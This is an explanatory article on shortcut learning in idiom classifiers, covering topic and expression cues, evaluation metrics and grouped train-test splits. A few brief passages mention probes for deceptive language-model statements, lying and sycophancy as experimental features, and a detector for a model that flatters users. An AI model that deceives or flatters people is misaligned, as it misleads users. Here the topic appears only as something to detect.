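# Topic and Co-occurrence Shortcuts in Language Models, and How Held-Out Topics and Expressions Expose Them

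## Labels, topics and held-out data: the background

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set. One classification task, which researchers call idiom token identification, is telling literal from idiomatic language. *Topic Aware Probing* (Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, 2024) illustrates it with two sentences. "An angel hovered over their heads, blowing a yellow trumpet" is about an instrument, so the right label is *literal*. "And we will blow our own trumpet somewhere else and sometime else" is about boasting, so the right label is *idiomatic*. The paper's classifier receives the whole sentence, with no indication of which phrase matters.

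A program could label both sentences correctly using only their subject matter, without detecting whether anyone is playing a trumpet. Suppose that in its labelled training examples, sentences about angels, orchestras and brass bands were nearly all literal, while sentences about business and politics were nearly all idiomatic. If a jazz critic then complained that a bandleader is forever blowing his own trumpet, the program would label the sentence literal because it is about music, even though the phrase is used idiomatically.

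Another shortcut is lexical memorisation, which means learning which label usually goes with a word or phrase, whatever the context. If every training sentence with "blow the whistle" were about exposing wrongdoing, a classifier could store the phrase with its usual label and ignore the words around it. It would then mislabel a sentence about a referee blowing the whistle. The word or phrase whose use the classifier has to judge is called the *expression*.

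The subject matter and the phrase both serve as shortcuts in these examples. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the label names, so it may not predict the label in other data. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, sort shortcuts in text into three kinds, based on particular words, the style of the writing and the concepts under discussion. In one of their examples, a film-review classifier answers "positive" whenever a review mentions Spielberg, because his name appeared mostly in favourable reviews.

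With idioms, a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from legitimate evidence. The word "trumpet" in a sentence that otherwise has nothing to do with music is a sign of figurative use. *Shapley Idioms* (Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) describes earlier research that used this kind of mismatch, after finding that figurative expressions fit less well with the surrounding text than literal ones do. A classifier that compares the expression with the surrounding text should still work when the topic changes, unlike one that predicts the label from the surrounding text alone.

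### Training sets and test sets

Developers divide their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to train the classifier, and a test set, which they use to evaluate it afterwards. They usually split the examples at random, so the test set has new sentences but the same topics, the same expressions, and roughly the same pairing of topics and labels.

Write *X* for the text and *Y* for its label. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, state the condition that a random split is meant to satisfy as

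*P*train(*X*, *Y*) = *P*test(*X*, *Y*),

which means that every combination of text and label is as likely in the test data as in the training data. A test that meets this condition is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test breaks it, by drawing on a different source or a different mixture: idioms from newspapers for training, say, and idioms from novels for testing.

The weakness of the in-distribution test follows from the equation. If music goes with *literal* in the training data, it also goes with *literal* in the test data, so the shortcut scores as well there as real detection would. A random split can expose a classifier that has only memorised individual sentences, but not one that has memorised subject matter. How well the second kind scores depends on how strongly topic and label are associated.

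One remedy is a grouped split, which puts all the sentences on one topic, or all those with one expression, in either the training set or the test set. The classifier is then tested on topics or expressions for which it had no labeled examples in training.

### Language models, embeddings and probes

Most recent text classifiers build on a language model, a neural network that learns by predicting words from other words. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), the two models in *Topic Aware Probing*, learned by filling in blanked-out words in ordinary text. The GPT models learn by predicting the next word. BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by 2026 standards, and results on them are now historical, but much of the evidence about idioms comes from them.

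A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. In BERT and its successors, a word's embedding also depends on the sentence it is in, so "trumpet" has a different embedding beside "angel" than beside "our own". Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher averaged BERT's word embeddings to get a single embedding of 768 numbers for each sentence. Because the average includes the surrounding words, "angel" affects the sentence embedding just as "trumpet" does.

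There are several ways to turn a language model into a classifier. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on labelled examples. Probing leaves the model unchanged. Researchers feed sentences to the model, collect the embeddings, and train a small separate classifier on them. Users of large recent models often skip training and put a few labelled examples into the prompt. Models can still rely on shortcuts in this setting, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys them.

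Researchers use probes to find out what a model's embeddings contain. If subject matter predicts the label, a probe could distinguish idiomatic from literal sentences equally well using embeddings that contain only information about subject matter. Its success therefore doesn't show that the embeddings contain information about idiomatic use, though researchers usually infer this.

They do carry subject matter, almost by construction. A topic is what a text is about, and researchers usually measure it by co-occurrence, the tendency of certain words to appear together, as "trumpet" does with "trombone" and "concert", or "merger" with "shareholders". Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher point out that co-occurrence is directly relevant to these models' training task, since guessing a missing word from its neighbours depends largely on knowing which words go together.

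A word can also co-occur with a label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measure this with a simple ratio,

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of a word's appearances that carry label *l*. If "trumpet" appears in 20 training sentences and 18 of them are idiomatic, the ratio is 0.9, and a classifier that knew nothing else would do well to answer "idiomatic" whenever it saw the word.

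### Three scores

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A classifier that labels 90 of 100 sentences correctly has an accuracy of 90%. This figure is easy to misread because it depends on how common each label is. If 90 of those 100 sentences are idiomatic, a program that always answers "idiomatic" also scores 90%. Real data sets are seldom so unbalanced, but a program can still score above 50% this way. In one test set that Nedumpozhimana, Klubička and Kelleher used, about 61% of the 276 sentences were idiomatic, so the baseline for a classifier with no skill is 61% rather than 50%.

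Macro F1 corrects for much of this by scoring each label separately. For the label *literal*, precision (*P*) is the share of sentences the classifier labels literal that are literal, and recall (*R*) is the share of literal sentences that it labels literal. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

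On the same 100 sentences, 90 idiomatic and 10 literal, the program that always answers "idiomatic" has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 is about 0.95 on *idiomatic* and 0 on *literal*, for a macro F1 of 0.47. A classifier that calls ten sentences literal and is right about five of them also has an accuracy of 90%, because it mislabels five sentences of each class. But its F1 is 0.94 on *idiomatic* and 0.5 on *literal*, for a macro F1 of 0.72.

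However, papers use the name "macro F1" for different measures. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that some papers use it for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same answers. *Shapley Idioms* uses it in yet another way, averaging over expressions, so "hit roof", with 5 test sentences, counts as much as "make scene", with 10.

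The third score, AUC, suits classifiers that output a number, such as a degree of confidence that a sentence is idiomatic. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off for labelling a sentence idiomatic changes. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two idiomatic sentences get 0.9 and 0.4, and two literal ones get 0.6 and 0.1. The idiomatic sentence has the higher number in three of the four idiomatic-literal pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and one no better than chance gives 0.5, however common each label is. An AUC well under 0.5 means that the classifier tends to give literal sentences higher numbers than idiomatic ones.

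AUC can also be misleading when positives are very rare. The curve measures false alarms as a fraction of all negatives, as *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, so a small fraction can still be a large number. With 10,000 negatives and 50 positives, a false-alarm rate of 1% looks excellent but produces 100 false alarms, twice the number of positives.

### A short history of shortcut learning

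People suspected that a learner might be right for the wrong reason long before computers existed. The horse Clever Hans seemed able to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from his handler, and researchers still use his name for the effect. In language processing, the problem became hard to ignore in 2018, with a task called natural language inference. A classifier gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, the hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine it.

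Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large and popular data set, it got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because of how crowd workers had written the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to invent a hypothesis for each label, and they often used a negation when they needed a contradiction. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". As a result, words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of the label *contradiction*.

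Gururangan and colleagues then re-evaluated three leading systems that read both sentences. The best scored 86.5% on the full test set and 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. The shortcut had therefore inflated the full-set score, but 72.7% is still far above guessing, so the system must have been using something besides the cues that the hypothesis-only classifier could find. Working at the same time, Poliak and colleagues tried hypothesis-only models on ten data sets and, on six, did better than always guessing the most common label. They gained nothing on several of the others, so the problem lay in particular data sets and not in the task.

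A hypothesis-only model is one kind of partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of the input to test whether that part is enough. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. One chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to it, then trains a new model from scratch on what is left and tests it. For idioms, one could keep only the expression or only the rest of the sentence. A high score means that a classifier can solve the data set, to some extent, in a way nobody intended. A low score is much weaker evidence that no such shortcut exists. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, chosen so that only the pair gave away the label. A model that saw both could score perfectly without doing any inference, but a partial-input baseline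 would not reveal this shortcut.

A high score from a fragment of the input shows that a cue to the label exists, but does not establish that a model given the whole input relies on it. Xu and Gao (2026) make this point in *Auditing Failure Attribution* about a very recent kind of benchmark, in which a large language model has to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the model's answers change.

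*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general account of shortcuts, drawing together failures from vision, language and game-playing. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, because it learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training data favours shape, the intended rule, and testing on the same layout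 can't show which rule the network learned.

In the trumpet sentences, topic and expression play the role that location plays for the stars and moons. Testing a classifier on topics or expressions absent from its training data is like moving the moon. How much of a high score remains on such a test, and why does that depend on whether the topics or the expressions are new? The same questions arise wherever a label can correlate with topic or wording, as in detecting arguments, deciding whether two texts share an author, and using probes meant to tell whether a language model's statement is true or deceptive.

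## How a link between topic and label produces high accuracy

Suppose a program never reads the sentence. It gets only the group the sentence belongs to, either a topic or an expression, and it knows how common each label is in that group. The best it can do is give every sentence its group's most common label. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = Σ *P*(*g*) × max *P*(*y* | *g*),

where *P*(*g*) is the share of all sentences that fall in group *g*, and *P*(*y* | *g*) is the share of that group's sentences with label *y*. The maximum picks out the most common label, and the sum runs over the groups.

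In an invented dataset, half the sentences are about music and half are about business. The music sentences are 90% literal and 10% idiomatic, and the business sentences are the reverse. A program that uses only the topic answers "literal" for music and "idiomatic" for business, and scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so using the topic adds 40 percentage points. This accuracy is uneven, though, because the program gets every literal sentence about music right and every idiomatic one wrong.

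Gardening was not a topic in the training data. If sentences about it have an even mix of labels, the program scores 50% on them whichever label it picks. The program can score even lower on a familiar topic if the mix of labels changes. In a magazine where 60% of the sentences about music are idiomatic, it still answers "literal" and scores 40% on them.

The formula always gives at least the accuracy of guessing the most common label overall. The two are equal when the same label is most common in every group, so a group raises the result only if its most common label differs from the overall one. Splitting the groups further never lowers the result. With one sentence per group it reaches 100%, but that score is meaningless because none of those groups will appear again.

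### The same sum on real idioms

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues list 26 expressions, with the number of sentences for each and the percentage that are idiomatic. Of the 1,234 sentences, 772 are idiomatic, so always guessing "idiomatic" is right 62.6% of the time. From the same figures, we can calculate that guessing each expression's more common label gets 949 sentences right, or 76.9%.

The whole gain of 177 sentences comes from the eight expressions that are mostly literal in this data. Three of them account for 129: "see stars" (5 idiomatic sentences out of 61), "hit the wall" (7 out of 63) and "pull someone's leg" (11 out of 51). For the other 18 expressions, the usual label is "idiomatic" anyway, so knowing the expression doesn't improve accuracy.

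If an expression is missing from the training data, the program has no usual label for it and defaults to "idiomatic". Leaving out each of the 26 expressions in turn returns the program's score over all the sentences to 62.6%. Pure lexical memorisation would therefore produce a gap of about 14 points between seen and unseen expressions on this data. The same calculation by topic would need a topic for every sentence, and the result would depend on how finely the topics were divided.

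### Three cues in one sentence

A classifier can use at least three cues to label a sentence containing "blow trumpet". The first is the expression's usual label, which is *idiomatic* in 19 of the expression's 29 sentences. The second is the topic's usual label, such as *literal* for music. The third is the combination of topic and expression, such as a trumpet in a text unrelated to music.

The pairing can carry all the information when neither usual label carries any. Suppose these four combinations are equally common:

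| | Text about music | Text about plumbing |
|---|---|---|
| "blow trumpet" | literal | idiomatic |
| "pull plug" | idiomatic | literal |

Half of the examples of each expression are literal, and so are half of the examples in each topic. The formula gives 50% accuracy when the examples are grouped by expression or by topic alone, but 100% when they are grouped by both together.

When expressions are held out, a classifier can no longer rely on an expression's usual label, but it can still rely on the topic's. The reverse is true when topics are held out, which is one reason to expect different scores from the two splits. The pairing of topic and expression could still help on both splits, but only if the classifier has learned something general from it, such as that a word out of place in its surroundings is likely to be figurative. A classifier that had only memorized the four combinations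 could not use them to label a fifth.

The link between topic and label helps more for some expressions than for others. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured how far the topics of an expression's idiomatic sentences diverge from those of its literal sentences, and found values from 0.02 for "make a face" to 3.01 for "take root". The literal and idiomatic uses of "make a face" appear in similar kinds of text, whereas "take root" appears in different kinds of text when it refers to plants than when it refers to ideas. Even a strong link can mislead, as when a jazz critic accuses a bandleader of blowing his own trumpet, because the expression is idiomatic but the topic of music suggests the literal meaning.

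### Why topic is easy to read from a language model

Classifiers built on language models have the topic available before they see a single label. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, explain why with a result from probability theory. In simplified form, a model that predicts the next word well has to behave as if it computed

*p*(next word | words so far) = Σ *p*(next word | topic) × *p*(topic | words so far),

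with the sum running over topics. Say the words so far make it 95% likely that a text is about music and 5% likely that it is about business, and that "trumpet" is a hundred times as common in music texts. Nearly all of the probability of "trumpet" then comes from the music term. A model can't get such predictions right without some estimate of the topic, and the place to keep that estimate is the embedding from which it makes the prediction.

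The theorem covers only texts in which word order doesn't matter, unlike real sentences. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should still hold roughly for topic, because shuffling a text's words barely changes its topic. They tested this on GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, which are all old models now. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical method that infers topics from the words that occur together, to assign each document a mixture of 20 topics. They then used a linear probe to predict the main topic from the language model's embedding.

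The best model reached 62.9% accuracy on newsgroup posts and 88.5% on Wikipedia articles, where random guessing would get 5%. A GPT-2 with random weights is a fairer baseline, because even an untrained network gives different words different embeddings. It reached 27.3% and 58.1%, and training on word prediction accounts for the remaining gap. Model size hardly mattered. On the newsgroup posts, Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored about one point more than the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million.

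Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, proved a related result for models that fill in blanked-out words. Their proof covers a single-layer network and an artificial language in which no word belongs to two topics. Under those conditions, the best possible embeddings are more alike, on average, for words on the same topic than for words on different topics. If the embeddings are frozen, the network can instead store the topics in its attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to predicting another. The embeddings in full-sized BERT also reflect topic. For example, those of "frog", "toad" and "lizard" resemble each other more than they resemble those of "Mozart" or "algebra".

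Zhang and colleagues suggest that the argument should extend beyond topic to other properties that depend little on word order, such as who wrote a text or how the writer felt about the subject. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024) generalises it to other hidden sources of a sequence. A probe for almost any property therefore has several easier properties it could use instead.

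### Which cue a classifier picks up

When two cues predict the label equally well, as shape and location did for the stars and moons, which one a classifier learns depends on other properties of the cues or on the model.

A set of experiments from 2026 used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to measure which of two linked features a classifier learns. The researchers chose 37 features that a text can have or lack, including Spanish rather than English, code rather than prose, a formal tone, and false statements. They then linked the features in pairs. In one case, every training text in one class was Spanish and contained code, and every text in the other was English prose. The test texts were Spanish prose and English code, so a classifier that grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code had learned language. The researchers could build 663 of the possible pairs, and they linked each pair both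 ways, such as Spanish with code and then Spanish with prose, for a total of 1,326 tests. Both classes drew on the same pool of subjects, so the classifier could not use topic to tell them apart.

Language beat code, and a single rating per feature, like a chess player's, was enough to predict most results. The researchers predicted the winner of each pair using ratings fitted to all the other pairs. The higher-rated feature won in 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the model and in 96.5% when they trained a probe on its averaged embeddings. Features that change the whole text, such as language or spelling with digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest.

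For probes there is a simple explanation. Treat a text's averaged embedding as a common centre, plus or minus a vector **a** for one feature and plus or minus a vector **b** for the other. The two training classes then sit at **a** + **b** and −**a** − **b**, and a simple probe scores texts along the line between them. A test text that has the first feature but not the second sits at **a** − **b**, so its score is

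(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the average further. Real embeddings are more complicated than this, but the measured strengths fit the prediction well for probes and much less well for fine-tuning.

The 37 features did not include idiomatic use of a single phrase, so applying the result to idioms is an inference. In a sentence embedding made by averaging, subject matter affects most of the content words, while the figurative sense of "trumpet" belongs to one phrase. If topic perfectly matched label in training, a probe would probably rely on topic.

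Real data is seldom so extreme, and a few counterexamples can help a lot. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It failed systematically where the difference in strength was large. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped with fine-tuning but did almost nothing for probes. An AI system ran most of these experiments under human direction. Their author thinks the overall account is about 80% likely to be right, but expects at least one conclusion to be wrong.

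The strength of a cue also depends on its kind. Zhou and colleagues divide their three classes of shortcut into seven types. In occurrence shortcuts, the cue is a single term, a set of synonyms, or a category such as city names. In style shortcuts, it is the text's formality or an author's writing style. In concept shortcuts, it is which subjects the text mentions or its opinion of a related subject. In idiom data, predicting an expression's usual label is a single-term shortcut, and predicting a topic's usual label is a concept shortcut.

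They planted each type in training data and then tested models twice, once with the planted link intact and once with it reversed. To plant a single term, for example, they added "honestly" to every text labelled *excitement* and to none labelled *neutral*, with the labels in between getting it some of the time. These are the macro F1 scores for BERT and for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024:

| Planted shortcut | BERT, intact | BERT, reversed | Llama 3 8B, intact | Llama 3 8B, reversed |
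|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" (emotions) | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Author's style (emotions) | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Subject mentioned (beer reviews) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Opinion of a related subject (beer reviews) | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The subject-mentioned row comes closest to a topic shortcut. The models had to rate how a beer feels in the mouth, and the planted cue was whether the review also discussed its smell or appearance. When the link was reversed, BERT lost 13 points and Llama 3 lost 2, which is some evidence that newer models rely on topic less heavily than BERT did. But the reviews stated the right answer almost outright ("awesome mouthfeel"), so a model could do well with little use of the shortcut. Idioms don't provide such explicit clues. Larger models were also not reliably more resistant to shortcuts. With "honestly" planted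 in restaurant reviews, Llama 2 13B fell from 0.72 to 0.16, while the smaller 7B version fell only from 0.51 to 0.47.

### When topic is legitimate evidence

People also use topic when they read. In a review of research on how people read figurative language, Carrol and Littlemore conclude that a supportive context helps readers tell figurative from literal idioms. *The processing of familiar English L2 phrasal verbs* tracked the eye movements of people learning English and found that a context favouring the literal or the figurative meaning made that meaning easier to reach, though only in the later stages of reading. *Context and Literality in Idiom Processing*, which timed people as they read, found that context played a limited role and that how literally one can take an idiom sometimes mattered more. Still, a classifier that ignored the subject of the text would lose information that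 human readers use.

The strict view is that this doesn't matter. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" in a film review counts as a spurious cue, since a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic. On this view, a topic's usual label and an expression's usual label are both shortcuts, and a test should require combinations like the pairing in the trumpet-and-plug table.

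Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a word starts out equally common with both labels, and whoever collects the examples throws away a fraction *r* of those containing it that have one of the labels. The other label's share of the remaining examples with that word is then 1/(2 − *r*), or two thirds if *r* is a half, however large the dataset is. But they concede that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify real reviews accurately.

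Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the strict view treats plainly different cues alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may go with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence as praise, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The right label doesn't depend on "pizza", which makes it the more worrying cue. In his toy example, a number α sets how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint. At α = 0.8 the mixes are 90/10 and 10/90, as with music and business above, but another set of reviewers writing the same English could have an α of −0.8. Co-occurrence rates vary between sources of text, whereas the meanings of words are fairly stable.

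Topic looks less spurious for idioms than pizza does under Eisenstein's replacement test. If the words "blew his trumpet" are moved from a concert review to a report on a chief executive, the correct label usually changes. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats cues of this sort as a separate class. The label depends on them, so a classifier shouldn't be required to give the same answer when they change. But it shouldn't rely on topic alone, because topic is only a clue to what the writer meant.

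The strict view is also hard to limit to single words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends it to some combinations of words, on the grounds that a model able to exploit single words can exploit those combinations too. By that reasoning, "trumpet" together with "concert" could also be a spurious cue, and it becomes hard to say what a classifier may use.

A better approach is to ask what the classifier is for. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 judged a cue by whether it causes the label. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the cue would not generalise to new data. Other objections were that the cue was irrelevant to the task, harmful, or not one a human would use. Bell and Wang point out that papers rarely specify which new data they mean, and that no cue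 holds in every conceivable setting. Whether a cue generalises can therefore be judged only for a specified setting.

To test whether the cue keeps its link to the label where people will use the model, one could label a few hundred sentences from that setting by hand and compare the mix of labels in each topic with the mix in training. If sentences about music are still about 90% literal, topic is evidence and the classifier may as well use it. If the figure is 60%, or if most of the topics are new, the classifier will be less accurate than its training score suggests. When nobody knows the setting in advance, a rougher substitute is to check the link across several sources. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) notes that text already comes divided by source, into encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles, and applies the principle that a model should learn only the relationships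 that hold in all of them.

A cue can pass this test and still be a bad one to rely on. The topic-only program with 90% accuracy gets every idiomatic sentence about music wrong, even if 90% of sentences about music remain literal. Those errors may be tolerable in a search engine, but a detector for rare cases, such as a model flattering a user who was not asking for approval, is meant to catch the exceptions that the cue gets wrong.

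## Grouped train-test splits: how to build them and what they show

A grouped split keeps some topics or expressions out of training and tests the classifier on them. It needs only the data already at hand, so it takes less work than hand-labelling sentences from the setting where people will use the classifier. It can also be used when nobody knows that setting yet.

To define it, let *g* be a function that assigns every example to one group, such as its topic or its expression. A split is grouped by *g* if

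*g*(*i*) ≠ *g*(*j*) for every training example *i* and every test example *j*.

A random split ignores *g*, so most groups end up on both sides. The definition leaves the choice of *g* open, and it matters a great deal. Here are twelve invented examples:

| Example | Expression | Topic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blow trumpet | business | idiomatic |
| 2 | blow trumpet | business | idiomatic |
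| 3 | blow trumpet | sport | idiomatic |
| 4 | blow trumpet | music | literal |
| 5 | see stars | travel | literal |
| 6 | see stars | travel | literal |
| 7 | see stars | music | literal |
| 8 | hit the wall | sport | idiomatic |
| 9 | hit the wall | sport | literal |
| 10 | hit the wall | travel | literal |
| 11 | pull the plug | business | idiomatic |
| 12 | pull the plug | music | idiomatic |

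If a developer groups these examples by topic and holds out business, examples 1, 2 and 11 go into the test set. "Blow trumpet" stays in training through examples 3 and 4, and "pull the plug" through example 12. If the developer groups by expression and holds out "pull the plug", the training data still has other sentences about business and music. Throughout the table, holding out any one topic leaves every expression in training, and holding out any one expression leaves every topic.

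### Three ways to build one

Grouped splits are usually made with cross-validation, which divides the data into *k* parts called folds, trains *k* times, tests each time on the fold left out, and averages the *k* scores. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library, describes several versions that never put the same group in both the training and test data.

Grouped *k*-fold keeps each group inside one fold. To fill the folds evenly, the developer can take the groups from largest to smallest and add each to the fold with the fewest examples so far. With two folds and the table grouped by expression, "blow trumpet" goes into fold A and "see stars" into fold B. "Hit the wall" also goes into B, which is still smaller, and "pull the plug" goes into A. Each fold then has six examples. The developer trains on A and tests on B, then does the reverse.

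Leave-one-group-out gives every group its own fold. For the table, this would take four rounds. The first would train on examples 5 to 12 and test on the four "blow trumpet" sentences. Each classifier gets as much training data as possible, but the test sets can be tiny and lopsided. For example, all three "see stars" sentences are literal, so AUC can't be computed for that round because it requires examples of both labels.

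The two-fold split above also has unbalanced labels. Fold A has five idiomatic sentences and one literal, and fold B has the reverse, so a classifier trained on one fold learns the wrong label mix for the other. Stratified grouped splitting is meant to give the folds similar label mixes while keeping groups whole. The scikit-learn version starts with the groups whose label counts are most uneven and puts each one wherever it leaves the mix most even across folds. Here it places "see stars" first, then puts "blow trumpet" in the other fold, "pull the plug" with "see stars", and "hit the wall" with "blow trumpet". One fold then has two idiomatic and three literal sentences, and the other has four idiomatic and three literal. No division of these four groups would give both folds exactly the same label mix, and according to the guide, this step-by-step rule can miss an exact match even where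 one exists.

Stratifying can change the result a lot. For example, a program could memorise each expression's usual label and give any new expression whichever label was more common in training. When all four expressions appear in training, it labels 10 of the 12 sentences correctly. It gets 2 right on the plain two-fold split and 5 on the stratified one. Neither split includes the held-out expressions in training, so the difference of three sentences comes from the label mix alone.

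With more groups, a developer can hold out a random set of them, score the classifier, and repeat. Holding out five of 26 expressions allows 65,780 different test sets, too many to try them all. scikit-learn's `train_test_split` function can't take groups into account, so it splits examples at random even when they are related.

### Known groups or new groups

A random split and a grouped split estimate different quantities. Write *f* for the trained classifier. The random split estimates

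P(*f*(*x*) is right | the group of *x* was in training),

and the grouped split estimates

P(*f*(*x*) is right | the group of *x* was not in training).

The difference between the two scores is the seen-unseen gap. The random-split score is the relevant one for a publisher who wants to sort new sentences containing the same 26 idioms, but a developer needs the grouped-split score if the classifier will be used on idioms that nobody labelled.

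Medical researchers have faced this choice with data from phones and wearable sensors, where one person may supply hundreds of short recordings. They call a random split "record-wise" and a split grouped by person "subject-wise". In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) give an example with four imaginary people and a program that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to illness in this group, and the program is right about half the time on a person whose recordings were not in its training data. But if each person supplies ten recordings and the split is random, the training data includes recordings from all four people. The program can then learn that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and score 100%.

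They then measured the effect on real recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the activity in each of 10,299 records. Under the record-wise split, its error was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. Under the subject-wise split, it was 27% with two people, 9% with all 30 people in two folds, and about 7% with all 30 in 30 folds. Even the lowest subject-wise error was more than three times the record-wise error.

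In the activity data, everyone performed all six activities, so recognising the person doesn't reveal the label. The advantage must come from having seen how that person walks or sits. In diagnosis, each person has only one label, so recognising the person reveals it, and the gap can be much larger. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, cut recordings of brain activity into overlapping two-second windows and trained random forests to detect ADHD in 121 children and Parkinson's disease in 149 adults. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall on patients and on healthy controls, so guessing scores 50%. Holding out whole participants lowered it from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's, so both classifiers did little better than guessing on new people.

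Saeb and colleagues checked both estimates by simulating patients and testing each classifier on new simulated patients. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, but the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap between them narrowed as more people were added, because individuals became harder to tell apart. Adding more expressions does not narrow the gap in this way, because each sentence still shows which expression it contains.

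The mistake was common. In a review of 62 papers that used such devices to predict clinical outcomes, Saeb and colleagues found that 28 had split record-wise. Those papers reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13.0% for the papers that split subject-wise. The papers tackled different problems, so this comparison alone can't show that the split caused the gap, but the gap is in the direction expected from the experiments.

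Their paper led to a published exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), in which Varoquaux agrees that the intended use should decide the split. A method for diagnosing new patients needs a test on new patients, but one that predicts how a known patient will fare can use that patient's past, so its test should hold out later measurements rather than whole people.

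### Choosing the group

A grouped split removes only the cues that its groups capture, and a badly chosen grouping may remove none. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes such a case in a dataset for sorting patients' messages by urgency, intended mainly for Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda. A program generated the million rows of the first version by inserting 184 symptom phrases into templates with varying openings, times and closing lines. The symptom phrase alone determined the label.

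One of the two test sets held out whole "families" of rows. No family was on both sides of the split, and no test row matched a training row word for word. But each of the 114,321 test rows contained a phrase that was also in the training set, so a classifier could have labelled them all by memorising phrases. The software had recorded this overlap in a file from the start, but people read only the figures for shared families and identical rows.

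For the second version, Bayizere grouped by phrase and merged any two phrases when one contained the other, but this still left related phrases in different groups. Many symptoms came in two wordings with the same label, one for the patient and one for a relative, such as (roughly) "I have a fever and a rash all over my body" and "my child has a fever and a rash all over". Of the 61 symptoms with both wordings, 60 had them in separate groups. Comparing the text missed these pairs because the two wordings began differently and shared too few words. The rash example had a word overlap of 0.40, well below the near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. Bayizere had to join the pairs using the project's own records of which phrases described the same symptom.

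The same problem could arise with idioms if a script treated "blew his own trumpet" and "blowing a trumpet" as different expressions. The developer has to identify which shared features could let a model predict one example's label from another's, then merge all the groups that share them. However, merging leaves fewer groups to test on. In the twelve-example table, merging all examples that share a topic or an expression puts all twelve in one group, leaving nothing to hold out.

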